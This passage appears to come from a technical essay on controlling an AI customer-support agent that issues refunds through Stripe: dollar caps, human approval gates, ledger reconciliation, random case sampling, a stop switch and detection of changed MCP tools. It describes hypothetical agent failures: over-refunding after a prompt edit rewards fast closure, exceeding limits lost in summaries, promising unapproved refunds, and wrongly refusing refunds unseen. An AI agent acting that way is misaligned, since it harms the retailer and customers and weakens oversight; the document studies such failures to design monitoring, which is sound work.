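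Suppose the ten large refunds average $300. They total $3,000, which leaves $7,000 for the other 240, or about $29 each. The service caps small refunds at $10,000 in any 24 hours, which is enough for a busy day, and approved large refunds at $5,000. Refund losses therefore cannot exceed $15,000 in 24 hours. They would reach that amount only if the agent issued nothing but wrong refunds and reviewers approved all the large ones. If reviewers refused the large ones, the loss could not exceed $10,000.

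The cap has to apply to any 24-hour period, because one that reset at midnight would allow $20,000 in refunds within a few minutes around midnight. It also has to count dollars. Stripe's rule can limit the number of requests in a period, but 300 refunds of up to $200 each could still total $60,000.

Someone could raise the threshold, so the retailer also requires a second person to approve changes to the approval rules. Stripe supports this and logs each change.

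### Matching refunds to the ledger

Before sending a refund, the service logs the charge, the amount and the idempotency key. A separate program checks each log entry against Stripe's *Balance report*, an itemised history of everything that changed the retailer's balance, and each refund in the report against the log.

A day's report is normally ready by noon the next day, according to Stripe's *How report configuration works*. A refund made just after midnight on Monday might therefore go unnoticed until noon on Tuesday, 36 hours later. Sigma, which businesses use to query their Stripe data, would cut this delay to about three hours. Stripe also sends an event whenever somebody creates a refund, so a program that listens for these events can make the comparison within minutes. The retailer uses the events for speed and the report to catch any refunds the program missed.

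A refund missing from the retailer's log is the most serious mismatch, because it means someone or something bypassed the service. When the program finds one, it stops the agent and calls a person.

The program matches refunds only on the charge and the amount, and ignores the notes that Stripe's reports can include with each refund. If the agent wrote those notes, matching on them would compare the agent's account with itself. Both records also have to use the same time zone, or refunds near midnight will look like mismatches.

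The processor's ledger can contain mistakes. Stripe's *Payout reconciliation report* lists the transactions behind each automatic payment into the retailer's bank account, so the finance team can check Stripe's figures against the bank statement.

### Thirty cases a day

To find bad decisions that the agent carried out correctly, reviewers read 30 cases a day, chosen at random from those that no control has flagged. At five minutes each, this takes two and a half hours.

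If 1% of cases contain a fault, reviewers have a 26% chance of seeing at least one in a day (1 − 0.99^30) and a 95% chance in ten days, or 300 cases. By then the agent will have mishandled about 100 tickets. If each mistake was an unnecessary $40 refund, the retailer will have lost $4,000. Detection will take longer if reviewers overlook faults, which can be checked with seeded cases.

### Stopping the agent

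The stop switch blocks new tool calls and freezes the refund queue. At the normal rate, the queue contains about 20 small refunds worth just under $600, all of which somebody can still cancel.

An administrator then expires the key, which stops it working. Rotating the key would replace it, but the old key can keep working for up to seven days after a rotation unless the administrator chooses "Now". If somebody has stolen the key, they could keep using it during that time, and the caps in the refund service wouldn't apply. Reviewers also have to deny any open approval requests, since Stripe would carry out an approved one even though the agent had stopped.

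### A manager's edit rewards fast closure

A support manager adds a line to the prompt asking the agent to close each ticket in one reply, to help the team meet its target for closing times. Both owners sign the change because it looks harmless. But it gives the agent a new objective, and a refund is often the quickest way to end a conversation.

The harness detects the changed prompt and tests the new version on a fixed set of 200 old tickets before it goes live. If the agent refunds more of them than it should, the retailer finds out that day and loses only time.

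Suppose the old tickets are too simple to show the effect. Once the prompt is live, small refunds rise by 30%, from 240 to 312 a day. At $29 each, the extra ones cost about $2,100 a day. The total of $9,100 stays under the cap, and every refund matches the ledger. No control catches the increase until the alarm for refunds 20% above normal goes off at the 289th refund, around ten that evening. By then the retailer has lost about $1,900, and some customers have received money when they wanted a working product.

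A 15% rise would not set off the alarm and would cost about $1,050 a day. But 3.6% of tickets would then include an unnecessary refund, so each day's sample would have a 67% chance of containing at least one such ticket.

### A summary drops the refund limit

A customer and the agent exchange messages for a week about a broken coffee machine, and the harness has to summarise the history. In Chen's tests, summarising raised the breach rate for a $100 spending limit by 43 percentage points. Across all the rules tested, cutting the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15 raised the breach rate from 7% to 28%. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of users' limits in tool-using sessions of 10,000 tokens, but fewer in longer sessions. This is a reason to give each ticket its own session.

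Suppose a fault in the harness also stops it from re-inserting the policy, so the agent no longer has the $200 limit in its input. It requests a $450 refund as if it were routine. The limit is also in software, so the gate immediately holds the request for a person to review. No money is lost, but the agent may already have written to the customer promising $450. That promise would be the first harm if the model that checks emails didn't stop the message, though it might.

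A limit that exists only in text is more dangerous. Suppose a team leader wrote on the ticket that this customer already had a replacement and should get no more than $50. The summary omits the note, and the agent refunds $180, so the retailer loses $130. Because the refund is below the threshold and matches the ledger, the controls miss the error unless the ticket is in the sample, which has a chance of about 3%. If one such error occurs each day, ten days of sampling have a 26% chance of finding at least one.

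### A supplier adds a tool

The agent tracks parcels through an MCP server run by the delivery company. One day the company adds a tool for redirecting parcels to a new address. Suppliers often add tools, and they also change or remove existing ones. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 public servers and found that 907 tools appeared between consecutive sampled releases. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers and found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

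Whenever the retailer's harness fetches the tools, it compares each one's name, description and inputs with the approved list and hides anything new. A new ticket arrives about every 86 seconds, so the harness detects a new tool within minutes. Somebody then decides whether the agent needs it.

The comparison has to cover the inputs because a new input can give a familiar tool new powers. For example, if the tracking tool started to accept a web address for notifications, the agent could send a customer's details to a stranger. Ameur and colleagues found that none of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asks for fresh approval when an approved tool starts to accept more inputs.

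Strict comparison would have required 2,004 fresh approvals for the tools in the study, 807 of them for changes to a description or title alone. Asking only when a tool might accept something new would have required 645. A retailer with one such supplier can manage the strict version, and descriptions are worth checking because the model reads them.

An approved change can still make the agent worse at its job. When Liu and colleagues simulated such updates, GPT-5.4's task scores fell by 13.7%. The retailer therefore reruns its 200 old tickets after each change.

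### What the design would miss

A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition stays the same, and its version number won't reliably show the change. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools gave different responses, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. If the tracking tool began to report delivered parcels as lost, the agent would rely on those reports and refund the parcels.

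That fault and several others have cheap remedies:

| Fault | Why the design misses it | Cheapest addition |
|---|---|---|
| The tracking tool gives wrong answers | Its definition hasn't changed | Each morning, look up ten parcels whose fate the retailer already knows |
| A summary drops a limit written on one ticket | No software enforces it | A "maximum refund" field on the order, which the refund service checks |
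| 1% of refunds are wrong, but other tickets are fine | This is only 0.25% of tickets, so ten days of sampling have a 53% chance of finding one | Ten extra refund cases a day, about 50 minutes' work, which raise the chance to 83% |
| A customer gets a refund and also recovers the money through a bank dispute | The refund matches the log, and the dispute is a separate entry | Flag any charge in the ledger that has both |
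| A refund fails weeks later | The program matched it on the first day, but a bank can take up to 30 days to return the money | Send Stripe's notice of a failed refund to a person, who arranges another way to pay |
| A customer repeatedly claims that cheap parcels never arrived | Each refund is small and plausible | Count refunds per customer over 90 days and hold the third for a person |

Most of these controls apply only to money going out. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, no gate stops it, the ledger has no payment to match, and total refunds fall, which looks like an improvement. The random sample could find such cases, but slowly, and a customer who writes back to complain reaches the same agent. The cheapest addition is to include a phone number for a human reviewer in every refusal email and count each week how often that person overturns the agent's decision.
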